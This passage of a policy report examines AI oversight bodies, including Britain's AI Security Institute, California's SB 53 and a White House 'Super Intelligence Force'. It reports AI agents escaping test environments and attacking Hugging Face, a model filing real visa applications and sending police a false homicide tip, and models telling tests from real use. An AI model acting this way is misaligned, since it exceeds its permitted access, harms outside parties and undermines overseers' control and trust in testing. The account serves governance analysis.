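The institute probably influenced Burnham's warning, but it was not the only influence. He also told the committee that AI appeared to have assisted a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry the week before, and an attack on his own government may well have influenced him more than any report. The NCSC's response is easier to attribute to the institute. When the Zero Energy results came out, the NCSC published a post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), telling organisations to reassess their risks.

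The institute has achieved least in legislation. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to put binding rules on the companies developing the most powerful models. More than two years later, as calls for regulation grew louder, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose. Three years of test results had given ministers a much better understanding of the risk, but they could still choose not to change the law.

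### Consent, powers and priorities

Critics of the institute object first to its dependence on the companies it examines. Even a developer that agrees to testing can allow too little time for it. The four days with GPT-6.2 Astra were enough for a dozen runs on one range, but not for a thorough study of what the model might do. The usual reply is that testers get more through cooperation than they would through compulsion. Companies share unfinished models and switch off safeguards because they trust the institute with the results and want its expertise, including its links to the intelligence services. Voluntary testing has worked fairly well with companies that want to cooperate, but it gives no protection against a company with something to hide, which is when the public most needs an outside examiner.

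The institute also cannot act on bad results by blocking a release or fining anyone. The government has said from the beginning that the institute is not a regulator. Hogarth's 2024 progress report defended this approach on the grounds that premature or overly broad regulation of a fast-moving technology can damage innovation, and that ministers first needed a way to measure the risks. That argument was reasonable in 2024, when the team was a year old and had tested few models, but it has weakened as the measurements have improved. The government could meet both concerns by leaving the testers as scientists and giving another body the power to require access and act on their findings.

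The change of name in 2025 drew a different complaint. Kyle said that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. It set up a team on criminal misuse, including the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* reported that the technology site The Register summed up the message as "Enjoy your biased, racist AI", so long as nobody used it for terrorism or sex crimes. McKay, in *UK Rebrands AI Safety Institute to Focus on National Security Risks*, linked the change to a wider shift among Western governments towards promoting AI. Days before the change, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety".

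Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change, even though the announcement described a renewed focus. He was more right about the most extreme risks than his critics feared. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI under human control, a subject that the word "security" doesn't obviously cover. The critics have a better case on discrimination. Britain's equality and data protection regulators lack the institute's access to unreleased models, so a biased model could reach the public without any government tester having checked it for bias.

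An older objection is that the project draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. Before the Bletchley Park summit, more than 100 trade unions, charities and individuals complained in an open letter to Sunak that he had shut out the people most affected by AI, such as workers whom an algorithm could fire. The institute has since done some work on everyday use. In an experiment with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, its researchers and academic colleagues found that extra training could make a model up to 51 per cent more persuasive on political questions, but also less accurate. Another of its studies found that almost one in ten people in Britain used systems such as chatbots for emotional purposes every week. The objection still has some force, because neither study helps a worker fired by a faulty algorithm.

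But some harms once considered future risks are now occurring. In September 2023, Hogarth's team warned that an AI system approaching human ability at writing software could increase cybersecurity threats. Critics could fairly call that speculative at the time, but three years later the Prime Minister told Parliament about an attack on a government ministry.

### Institutes abroad

Other governments quickly copied the British institute. The United States announced its own during the Bletchley Park summit, Japan followed in February 2024, and Singapore, South Korea and Canada had institutes by the end of 2024. India and France announced theirs in early 2025. Britain signed agreements with the American and Canadian institutes to share methods and staff, and opened an office in San Francisco to be near the developers.

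In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, ten countries and the European Union agreed to connect these bodies in a network, which first met in San Francisco that November. In joint tests, several member institutes gave the same model the same tasks in different languages. They found that small differences in set-up, such as how a tester words an instruction or scores an answer, can change the result. Without this work, a government cannot tell whether another country's test result reflects the model or the way it was tested. The network, which Britain coordinates, dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

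Other countries adopted the institute's name more easily than they matched its abilities. Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years, which is less than a tenth of the British budget per year at 2025 exchange rates. Most members also have no large domestic developer they could press for access. They benefit mainly from shared methods and a chance to learn from the few institutes that get early access. That is still useful to a country that would otherwise depend on the companies' press releases.

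### A shared account of the evidence

The Bletchley Park summit also produced the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how to manage them. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning. The British institute provides its secretariat. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

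More than 100 independent experts contributed to the second edition. Over 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU, the OECD and the United Nations, nominated people to an advisory panel that comments on drafts. The founders took the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as their model, but while governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, Bengio and his writers have the final say over their text. This lets them work much faster, and they don't have to weaken a sentence to satisfy one country. But a government that has not approved the text can more easily ignore it. The United States, which had backed the first edition, did not back the second.

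The 2026 edition was narrower than its predecessor, concentrating on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. It reported that models had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and that several developers had added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their new models would help a novice make a biological weapon. It also found that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use, which makes every testing institute's results harder to trust. Twelve companies had published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risks in 2025. The report again described an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers may act too soon on thin evidence or wait for better evidence until it is too late.

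An annual report on AI goes out of date quickly, so Bengio's team published two short updates between the editions, in October and November 2025. Even so, the February 2026 edition came out two months before any model completed The Last Ones, and ten months before the institute reported on Zero Energy. The report is most useful for questions whose answers change slowly, such as which kinds of evidence to trust, and as a common starting point for officials from countries that otherwise agree on little.

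The United Nations now has a scientific panel too, and it also began with a temporary body. In September 2024, a 39-member advisory group appointed by the Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended an international panel of scientists to assess AI. World leaders endorsed the idea the same month. The General Assembly settled the panel's terms in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach.

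The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality. Its mandate covers the opportunities, effects and risks of AI, but not military uses. Each year it must produce a summary report that is relevant to policy without telling governments what to do. The General Assembly scheduled the first report for a meeting of all member states in Geneva in July 2026. The panel has a broader subject than Bengio's group and a stronger claim to speak to the whole world, including the many countries with no testing institute. It has no laboratory and no access to unreleased models, so its evidence about the newest systems has to come from companies, academics and the few governments that can do their own testing.

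## How did a California working group shape state law?

In California, a group of academics helped produce a state law within a year, although they had no laboratory and no access to unreleased models. Britain's institute can test models, but its results have not yet led to binding rules.

The working group's work began after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. California's legislature had passed the bill, written by Senator Scott Wiener, that August. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have required developers to have a written safety plan, a way to shut a model down completely and a yearly outside audit. The state could have sued developers if a model caused serious harm. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, whatever people used them for, and he wanted rules with a firmer basis in evidence.

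Newsom asked three people to help provide that basis: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's Supreme Court who was then running the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at Berkeley. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 that summer, so the bill's supporters had some reason to fear that a study would end the effort to pass such a law.

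### The working group's proposals

The three leaders, with help from 20 other scholars, published a draft in March 2025 and a final version on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) offered eight principles and took no position on any bill. It covered only frontier models and left out subjects such as jobs and the environmental effects of data centres.

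The working group started from the problem that companies know far more about their models than the government does. In a 2024 index of how much major developers disclosed, the average score was 34 per cent for training data, 31 per cent for efforts to reduce risk and 15 per cent for the models' effects after release. The group proposed a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would design and publish their own safety practices and outsiders would check their claims. A law of this kind may prevent little harm at first, but it gives legislators better evidence for writing later laws.

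The working group wanted more evaluation of AI models by independent researchers. Many companies' terms of service forbid outsiders to probe a model for dangerous behaviour, so the group favoured a safe harbour, which would legally protect people who do such research in good faith. It also wanted protection for whistleblowers. Existing laws often protect only employees who report a crime, but a company can release a dangerous model without breaking any law. The group therefore suggested that legislators consider protecting people who report risky but legal conduct, and perhaps extending protection to contractors.

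The group proposed requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. It advised starting with a "tightly defined set of harms", because agencies in other fields had been overwhelmed by trivial reports, and then widening the definition as officials learned more.

The hardest question was which companies to cover. The group warned against using company size, since a small firm such as China's DeepSeek can build a powerful model, while a huge retailer may only be experimenting with AI. Developers can estimate training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, in advance. But it is a poor guide to risk because it leaves out how many people use the model and how much calculation the model does while answering, so the group would use it only as a first filter. The group preferred thresholds based on dangerous abilities or effects, but researchers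 had not agreed on which tests to trust, and effects become visible only after release.

More than 60 people and organisations commented on the draft, and academia, business and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of the responses. Some objected to comparing AI companies with tobacco and oil companies, which had hidden evidence of harm, because AI companies already published safety reports. Others doubted that the state had enough technical staff. The group kept its comparisons but added newer evidence of risk, a discussion of free-speech limits on compulsory disclosure, and stronger criticism of compute thresholds. Several people also complained that the draft never defined an "incident" precisely, but the group left the definition to the legislature.

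### From report to statute

According to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, ten weeks before the working group's draft report came out. At first, the bill only revived two parts of SB 1047, whistleblower protection and a public computing cluster for researchers. The state Senate passed it in May. On 9 July, three weeks after the final report, Wiener added disclosure rules for the largest developers. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, published by his office, credited those rules to the working group.

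Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, 2025). It took about 15 months to get from the governor's request to a law in force, compared with 40 months from proposal to entry into force for the EU's AI Act.

| Subject | The working group's proposal | SB 53 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Developers publish their risks, safeguards and tests | Large developers publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Taken |
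| Data and effects after release | Developers disclose how they get data; developers or distributors report how people use models | No new duty; a separate state law covers training data | Left out |
| Outside evaluation | Independent checks, with a safe harbour for researchers | No audits or safe harbour; large developers state how far outside evaluators took part | Mostly left out |
| Whistleblowers | Consider covering legal but risky conduct, and contractors | Covers reports of catastrophic danger, but only from employees who work on serious safety risks | Changed |
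| Incident reporting | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users, narrow at first | Both kinds of report go to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Taken |
| Who is covered | Avoid company size; use compute only as a first filter; revise often | More than 10²⁶ training operations, plus annual revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties; officials advise on updates every year | Changed |

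The law relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they say. The law firm Steptoe notes that earlier proposals would have required outside audits and a "kill switch", and neither is in the statute. The revenue test is the kind of company-wide measure that the working group advised against. It spares start-ups most of the paperwork, but a small company with a very dangerous model also escapes the heaviest duties. Fines can reach $1 million, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50. That is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

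### How much did the report cause?

The law's backers gave the working group generous credit. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) presented the law as building on the group's recommendations, and quoted the group's three leaders as saying that it moved the state towards their principles. But the backers all had reasons to credit the group. Wiener needed Newsom, who had vetoed his previous AI safety bill, to sign this one, and crediting the group allowed Newsom to do so without appearing to have changed his mind.

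Most of the ideas were older than the group. SB 1047 already included safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the computing cluster. Three advocacy organisations, Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project, sponsored SB 53, according to a California Legislature analysis (2025). Bommasani and colleagues noted that legislators in New York and Illinois were considering similar bills.

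Companies also influenced the text. The legislature weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry, according to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). Late amendments also narrowed which employees could claim whistleblower protection, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it, while OpenAI opposed it.

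The two bills are useful to compare because they came only a year apart, with the same author, the same governor and the same party controlling the legislature. The important differences were that Newsom's own advisers had reported by the time he signed the second bill, and that it no longer had the first bill's audits, shutdown requirement and liability for harm. Newsom might have signed the softer bill without any report. But Wiener could not easily have known how far to soften it without the report, which listed duties that the governor's chosen experts were willing to defend. The working group probably deserves a large share of the credit for Newsom's signature but a small share for the ideas in the law.

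The US Senate also helped when it voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to drop a proposed freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. If the freeze had stayed in, Wiener would have had much less reason to expand SB 53 eight days later.

### The law's first year

In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a new coding model. OpenAI denied the accusation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

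SB 53 faced a much larger test in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later alleged that about 700 AI agents had attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the attack did not trigger the law's disclosure or enforcement rules. OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily.

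The gap came partly from the definition of a reportable incident, which the working group had left to others. SB 53's "critical safety incidents" mostly involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, but the agents had reached five customer datasets without physically hurting anyone. The group's advice to start with a narrow definition contributed to the gap, although it had also advised officials to keep revising the definition. It had described incident reporting mainly as a way to monitor models after release, and these models were still in testing. SB 1047 might have covered the hack, because it would have given developers 72 hours to report cases in which a model, acting on its own, increased the risk of critical harm. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that Newsom had vetoed the broader bill and signed a law that missed the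 hack, and that Wiener called this a mistake.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had opposed. It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, including conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. This would cover the July attack, but the request was fairly narrow and came from a company that had just had that kind of incident.

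Six weeks after his office subpoenaed OpenAI, Bonta sued the company on 16 November under California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. According to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026), Bonta alleges in his complaint that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If the allegation is right, his office used ordinary investigative powers to uncover dozens of incidents that had not become public through SB 53 or voluntary disclosure. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesman said the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

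Some of what companies report under SB 53 stays confidential, so the state may know more than the public. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first summary of incidents until 2027. Large developers also send the office quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warned that these quarterly summaries could become a formality unless officials analyse them and share what they learn.

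Supporters can point out that New York and Illinois now have similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) called mandatory transparency the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. In November, several people from the working group returned to the subject in *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Ziosi, Singer, Cuéllar and ten others. The paper called SB 53 a critical first step but said that California needed better evaluation and fuller reports of serious incidents. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and another co-author now works at the Office of Emergency Services. In December, legislators opened their new session with bills on independent oversight of frontier developers and on AI that improves itself (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026).

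Federal opposition to state AI laws threatens SB 53, but the government has so far acted against other laws. In January 2026 the Justice Department set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose main job is to challenge state AI laws, according to the law firm Baker Botts. In April the department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI law, apparently the first such federal action since the president ordered the campaign, according to the law firm Proskauer (2026). xAI has separately sued California over its training-data law. The Justice Department does not appear to have challenged SB 53 in court, and the law remains in force.

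### Why did the House task force achieve less?

The House Bipartisan Task Force on AI worked at about the same speed as the Californians, but no major federal law on frontier models followed its 89 recommendations. Congress did pass the Take It Down Act in 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The task force had also raised concerns about deepfakes, but the Senate passed an earlier version of the act before the task force reported.

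One likely reason is that California already had a bill in progress. When the working group finished, SB 53 had passed one chamber, and Wiener only had to amend it. The House members reported on 17 December 2024, 17 days before a new Congress began and every unfinished bill expired. The earlier cases also fit this explanation. NSCAI could put its proposals into a defence bill that Congress passes every year, while Vermont's task force had no such bill and waited much longer for a law.

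The California group's subject was also narrower than the House report's. The House report covered topics from farming and health care to copyright and energy, so its recommendations fell to many different committees. A narrow subject helps, but it isn't enough to produce a law, because SB 1047 was narrow and still failed.

Newsom's role as the only client probably mattered more. He had requested the study and blocked the previous bill. The House task force answered to the Speaker and the Democratic leader, and either could accept every recommendation without any becoming law, because legislation also needed agreement from the Senate and the president.

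Party control only partly explains why California passed an AI law and Congress did not. Democrats held California's governorship and large majorities in both houses, but they had also held them when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Republicans controlled the House, Senate and presidency from January 2025, and Congress still did not pass a general AI law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Republicans disagreed about overriding state AI laws.

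The best explanation for the record is that a bill was already waiting and the group's client had the power to approve it, though there are too few cases to measure each cause separately. The House task force may still have an effect. Its Republican co-chair, Jay Obernolte, released a draft bill in June 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, much as SB 53 does, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By December, neither sponsor had formally introduced the bill.

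## What is the White House's Super Intelligence Force meant to do?

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, when Congress still had no general law on frontier models. The Force's main job is to report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's responsibility for dealing with them (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, so the Force covers much more than the machines far beyond human ability that researchers usually mean by the term.

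### What came before it

Federal officials were already working on parts of the problem. Since November 2024, the TRAINS Taskforce has tested AI models for dangers in fields such as nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.

The centre that formed TRAINS has been less stable. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it became the industry's main point of contact in the government. Its director resigned in July 2026 after three months in the job, as TechNews reported in *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). By October the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

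In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) called the result a licensing system in practice.

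Congress had also told the Pentagon in December 2025 to set up its AI futures committee. So by the autumn of 2026 the government had testers, a way to access unreleased models and this committee, but they were in different departments and only the President could direct them all.

### The accord and the people in charge

Trump had first turned to the companies. At the end of September he met technology executives at the White House, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The six companies promised stronger internal controls, independent evaluations of their models and closer oversight by their boards. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding" and which in practice no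 court will enforce, also encouraged them to meet regularly and agree on safety standards.

The Force followed within a week. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator of American financial markets. Three other officials lead it with him:

- Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law.
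- Emil Michael is the Pentagon's chief technology officer.
- Scott Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management, which handles hiring rules for the federal civil service.

They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Other members include the vice-president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Trump said the Force would also consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and the companies that run critical infrastructure.

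The Force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter on 15 October, 11 days after the announcement. Many commissions take six months or more to reach that point, but the Force's leaders already had offices and staff. This arrangement made the Force faster to start but less independent, since Trump appointed all four leaders and they will judge his policy in the report they are writing.

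The public may also see little of the Force's work. If everyone on the Force counts as a federal official, the Federal Advisory Committee Act does not apply, so the Force can deliberate in private.

*White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the 120-day clock started when the charter was adopted. Counted from that meeting, the deadline is 12 February 2027. The House task force took about ten months to write its report, and NSCAI took more than two years.

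### A risk report from the science advisers

At its first meeting, the Force agreed to commission a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of outside experts and executives. The study will cover cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. It will also cover biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, which can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. Finally, it will examine "model control and accountability", meaning whether developers can keep their systems within set limits and who is responsible when they fail.

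The third area is the most unusual because a White House body has asked directly whether people can control the technology. The mandates of NSCAI and the House task force began with American leadership in AI, and a White House report ten years earlier concluded that such worries should have little effect on policy.

The choice of advisers is harder to defend. PCAST's first 13 members included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Google co-founder Sergey Brin, according to Particle.news' *Trump Names 13 Tech Leaders to PCAST to Advise on AI*. All three companies signed the accord and would bear the cost of any strict rule the study recommended. NSCAI drew a similar complaint. Executives know things about frontier models that outside academics don't, but they could share that knowledge as witnesses without writing the conclusions.

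### Audits, controls and boards

Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord. The six companies' promises initially had no deadlines. On 3 December, the Force's leaders and company executives agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's central goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, and deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

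On paper, this goes further than California's SB 53, which requires no audits. Six large developers have accepted, without a law requiring it, something like the yearly audits that the vetoed SB 1047 would have required.

The audits' usefulness will depend on their terms. Auditors will be a real check if they can inspect training records, question staff and publish unfavourable opinions, but not if they only read documents the company has selected and report only to its management. Financial auditing has the same weakness, since the company pays the firm that examines it. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress partly addressed this by creating a board to inspect the auditors of public companies, but nobody has that job for AI audits.

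### Reporting incidents

The Force received its first case on 9 October, before its first meeting. Anthropic reported that its models had used outside systems without permission on several occasions during tests. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) says one model submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. Its task was to fill in a practice copy of a government form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that when the copy failed to load, the model found and used the real form. The department processed none of the applications. Another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

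The Force's leaders responded the same day with a statement to every AI company. They said developers "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that the process was "not optional". But Curi and colleagues pointed out that the statement did not make clear how the government would enforce this or what the penalties would be.

At the 15 October meeting, the Force put Michael in charge of designing a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. The next day NIST, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, published voluntary practices for incidents that occur while developers train and test AI agents.

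The most useful work so far is that guidance's definition of a "super intelligence control incident." Such an incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and those actions compromise the rules or security measures its operator set up to limit the task or keep people in charge. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The definition excludes events caused mainly by an attacker's instructions, because in those cases a person was trying to make the system misbehave. The guidance also defines a near-miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident but did not become one.

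The July attack on Hugging Face fell outside SB 53's definition of an incident, but the federal definition would almost certainly cover models that escape from a test environment and break into another company. Of the two, only California's narrower definition comes with a legal duty to report. Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* on 30 November that companies were still deciding how, when and what to report, more than seven weeks after the Force had called notification compulsory.

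Even a strict duty to report would not help if a company doesn't know anything has happened. Anthropic's model sent the false tip in July, the company noticed in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic could have filed a report. In cases like this, the guidance's more routine advice may do more good, which is to keep logs that nobody can alter, preserve the evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause, and strengthen the controls before switching the system back on.

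Hoefer points out that an honest account of what failed, and of when the engineers knew, helps other developers avoid the same mistake but also helps anyone who wants to sue or prosecute the company. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the Force tried to reduce this risk in mid-November by advising federal agencies to limit, for at least 12 months, the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. Emergent is a software company, and its article gives conflicting dates for the meeting, so the details may be wrong. If the article is right, the advice came about five weeks after the Force's warning to companies.

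Aviation regulators have long offered some protection to pilots who report their own mistakes, and the approach has a good record. Federal agencies can promise to be lenient with AI companies that do the same, but they cannot stop a state attorney general from suing. California sued OpenAI that same month over incidents during testing.

### Law enforcement, infrastructure and jobs

In early November the Justice Department created a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI. The group is also the department's main link to the Super Intelligence Force, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). The new task force is separate from the AI Litigation Task Force of January 2026, which challenges state AI laws.

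This arrangement makes sense for crimes that people commit with AI, since prosecutors can learn quickly about new methods of attack. It is more awkward when the incident began inside an AI company, because the Force wants developers to report candidly but is in direct contact with the people who could prosecute them. Michael's system will need a clear rule on when a report may reach a prosecutor. Otherwise, companies' lawyers are likely to advise them to report as little as possible.

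The Force's work includes protecting the government's computer systems from attacks that use AI, and the science advisers will study the risk to essential services. Employment is not one of the three areas in the risk report, although PCAST's general brief includes AI's effects on workers. February's report may therefore include little about people who lose work to AI, unless the Force covers them under the "opportunities and risks" that Trump asked it to assess.

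### What powers does it have?

No statute created the Force, so it cannot block a model's release, fine a company or order one to hand over documents. It has announced no plan to seek these powers. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

Several of the force's members, however, run agencies that do have legal powers. The FTC has for many years sued companies for deceiving customers by breaking promises in their own privacy policies. Ferguson could try the same argument against a developer that publicly signed the accord and then ignored it. The Commerce Department has already shown that it can use export controls to force a model off the market. Companies that received the 9 October statement therefore had good reason to take it seriously.

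This kind of pressure works quickly, but it is hard to predict. The Force's statement shows a company only that officials would be displeased, whereas a statute would specify what it must report, to whom, by when, and the penalty for failing to do so. Officials could also treat two companies differently for the same conduct, and a new president could drop the arrangement in a day.

The Force also depends on technical staff whose independence is in doubt. On 12 October, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology adviser. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. In November, *Staff at U.S. center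 for AI safety* (PBS News, 2026) carried an Associated Press report that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

Closeness to political leaders does not always harm a testing body. Britain's institute has had direct access to the Prime Minister and still publishes results that embarrass developers. The American testers have less of the protection that publishing provides. In early November, the administration was declining to release information about how pre-deployment testing works, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). If outsiders can see neither the method nor the results, they cannot tell whether a White House official softened a finding.

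### Should the companies police themselves?

The administration relies on the accord because it wants to prevent "overregulation", as AFP reported in *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). The argument for this is reasonable. Engineers at the companies usually see a new kind of failure first, and they can change a shared standard in weeks, while Congress may need years. Complicated rules can also protect the largest companies from smaller competitors that can't afford the lawyers. And officials worry that the United States will lose ground to China if it slows its own developers.

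Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, thinks self-regulation can work, but only under conditions that the accord does not yet meet. Three days after the announcement, he predicted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that the six companies would form a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that sets standards for its own industry. He described five traps for that body and the Force.

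The first is letting the companies choose the standards. Nguyen expects that companies left alone would measure whether AI can develop itself, how capable it is in hacking, biology and chemistry, and how well people can control it. Intelligence agencies would also want to know whether a model can produce classified insights, and civil society groups would want to know whether it leaks personal information. He suggests that a national laboratory or similar research centre represent the security agencies in choosing the tests, and that a technology policy group represent the public.

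The second trap is a lack of legitimacy with the public and allies. Nguyen's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers and was supervised by Clayton at the SEC. FINRA has thousands of members and a board that includes directors from outside the industry, so a few firms cannot easily run it for their own benefit. Nguyen would open the AI body to government laboratories, public interest groups, and hospitals and banks that use the technology. If the companies rejected their advice, these members could say so publicly or take the dispute to a government overseer. Allied bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute would also have a forum.

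The third trap he warns about is responding badly to national security incidents, so he wants the Force and the companies to agree on notification procedures. Michael's assignment a week later closely matches this advice.

The remaining two traps, open-weight models and competition with China, are connected because many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese developers, who have not signed the accord. Strict standards for six American companies would not affect those models, but loosening the standards so that the six could keep up would defeat the purpose of having them.

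FINRA is a good example of self-regulation, but it works partly because of the law. Almost every American brokerage that deals with the public must join, FINRA can fine or expel its members, and the SEC must approve most of its rules. An AI company, by contrast, could leave the accord and go on selling its models. Nguyen recognises part of this difficulty, since he expects the Force to consider whether the AI body needs new legislation or executive action to support it.

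Critics of the accord doubt that companies would find and report their own failures. Anthropic discovered its incidents itself and told the government, which counts a little in the industry's favour. But outsiders learn only about the incidents a company chooses to reveal. If California's allegations against OpenAI are true, a company can appear open while keeping most of its incidents private.

*With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) makes a stronger case against leaving safety to the industry. Thallam argues that the recent failures came from badly built test environments, not from models outsmarting their developers, and that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented them. If so, the companies needed an incentive to follow existing standards, not a new body to set them. Thallam suggests that Congress could create an incident-reporting regime, which would at least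 penalize companies for hiding the results.

### Is the Force early?

The Force came late to the problem of AI agents running out of control during testing. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* describes other agents that broke out of test environments and got into outside companies, and one attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project. On 27 September, a week before Trump's announcement, Common Dreams reported in *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026) that some of the incidents under investigation involved government websites. Tens of thousands of incidents must include many trivial ones, but officials still had plenty of evidence to study before the Force existed.

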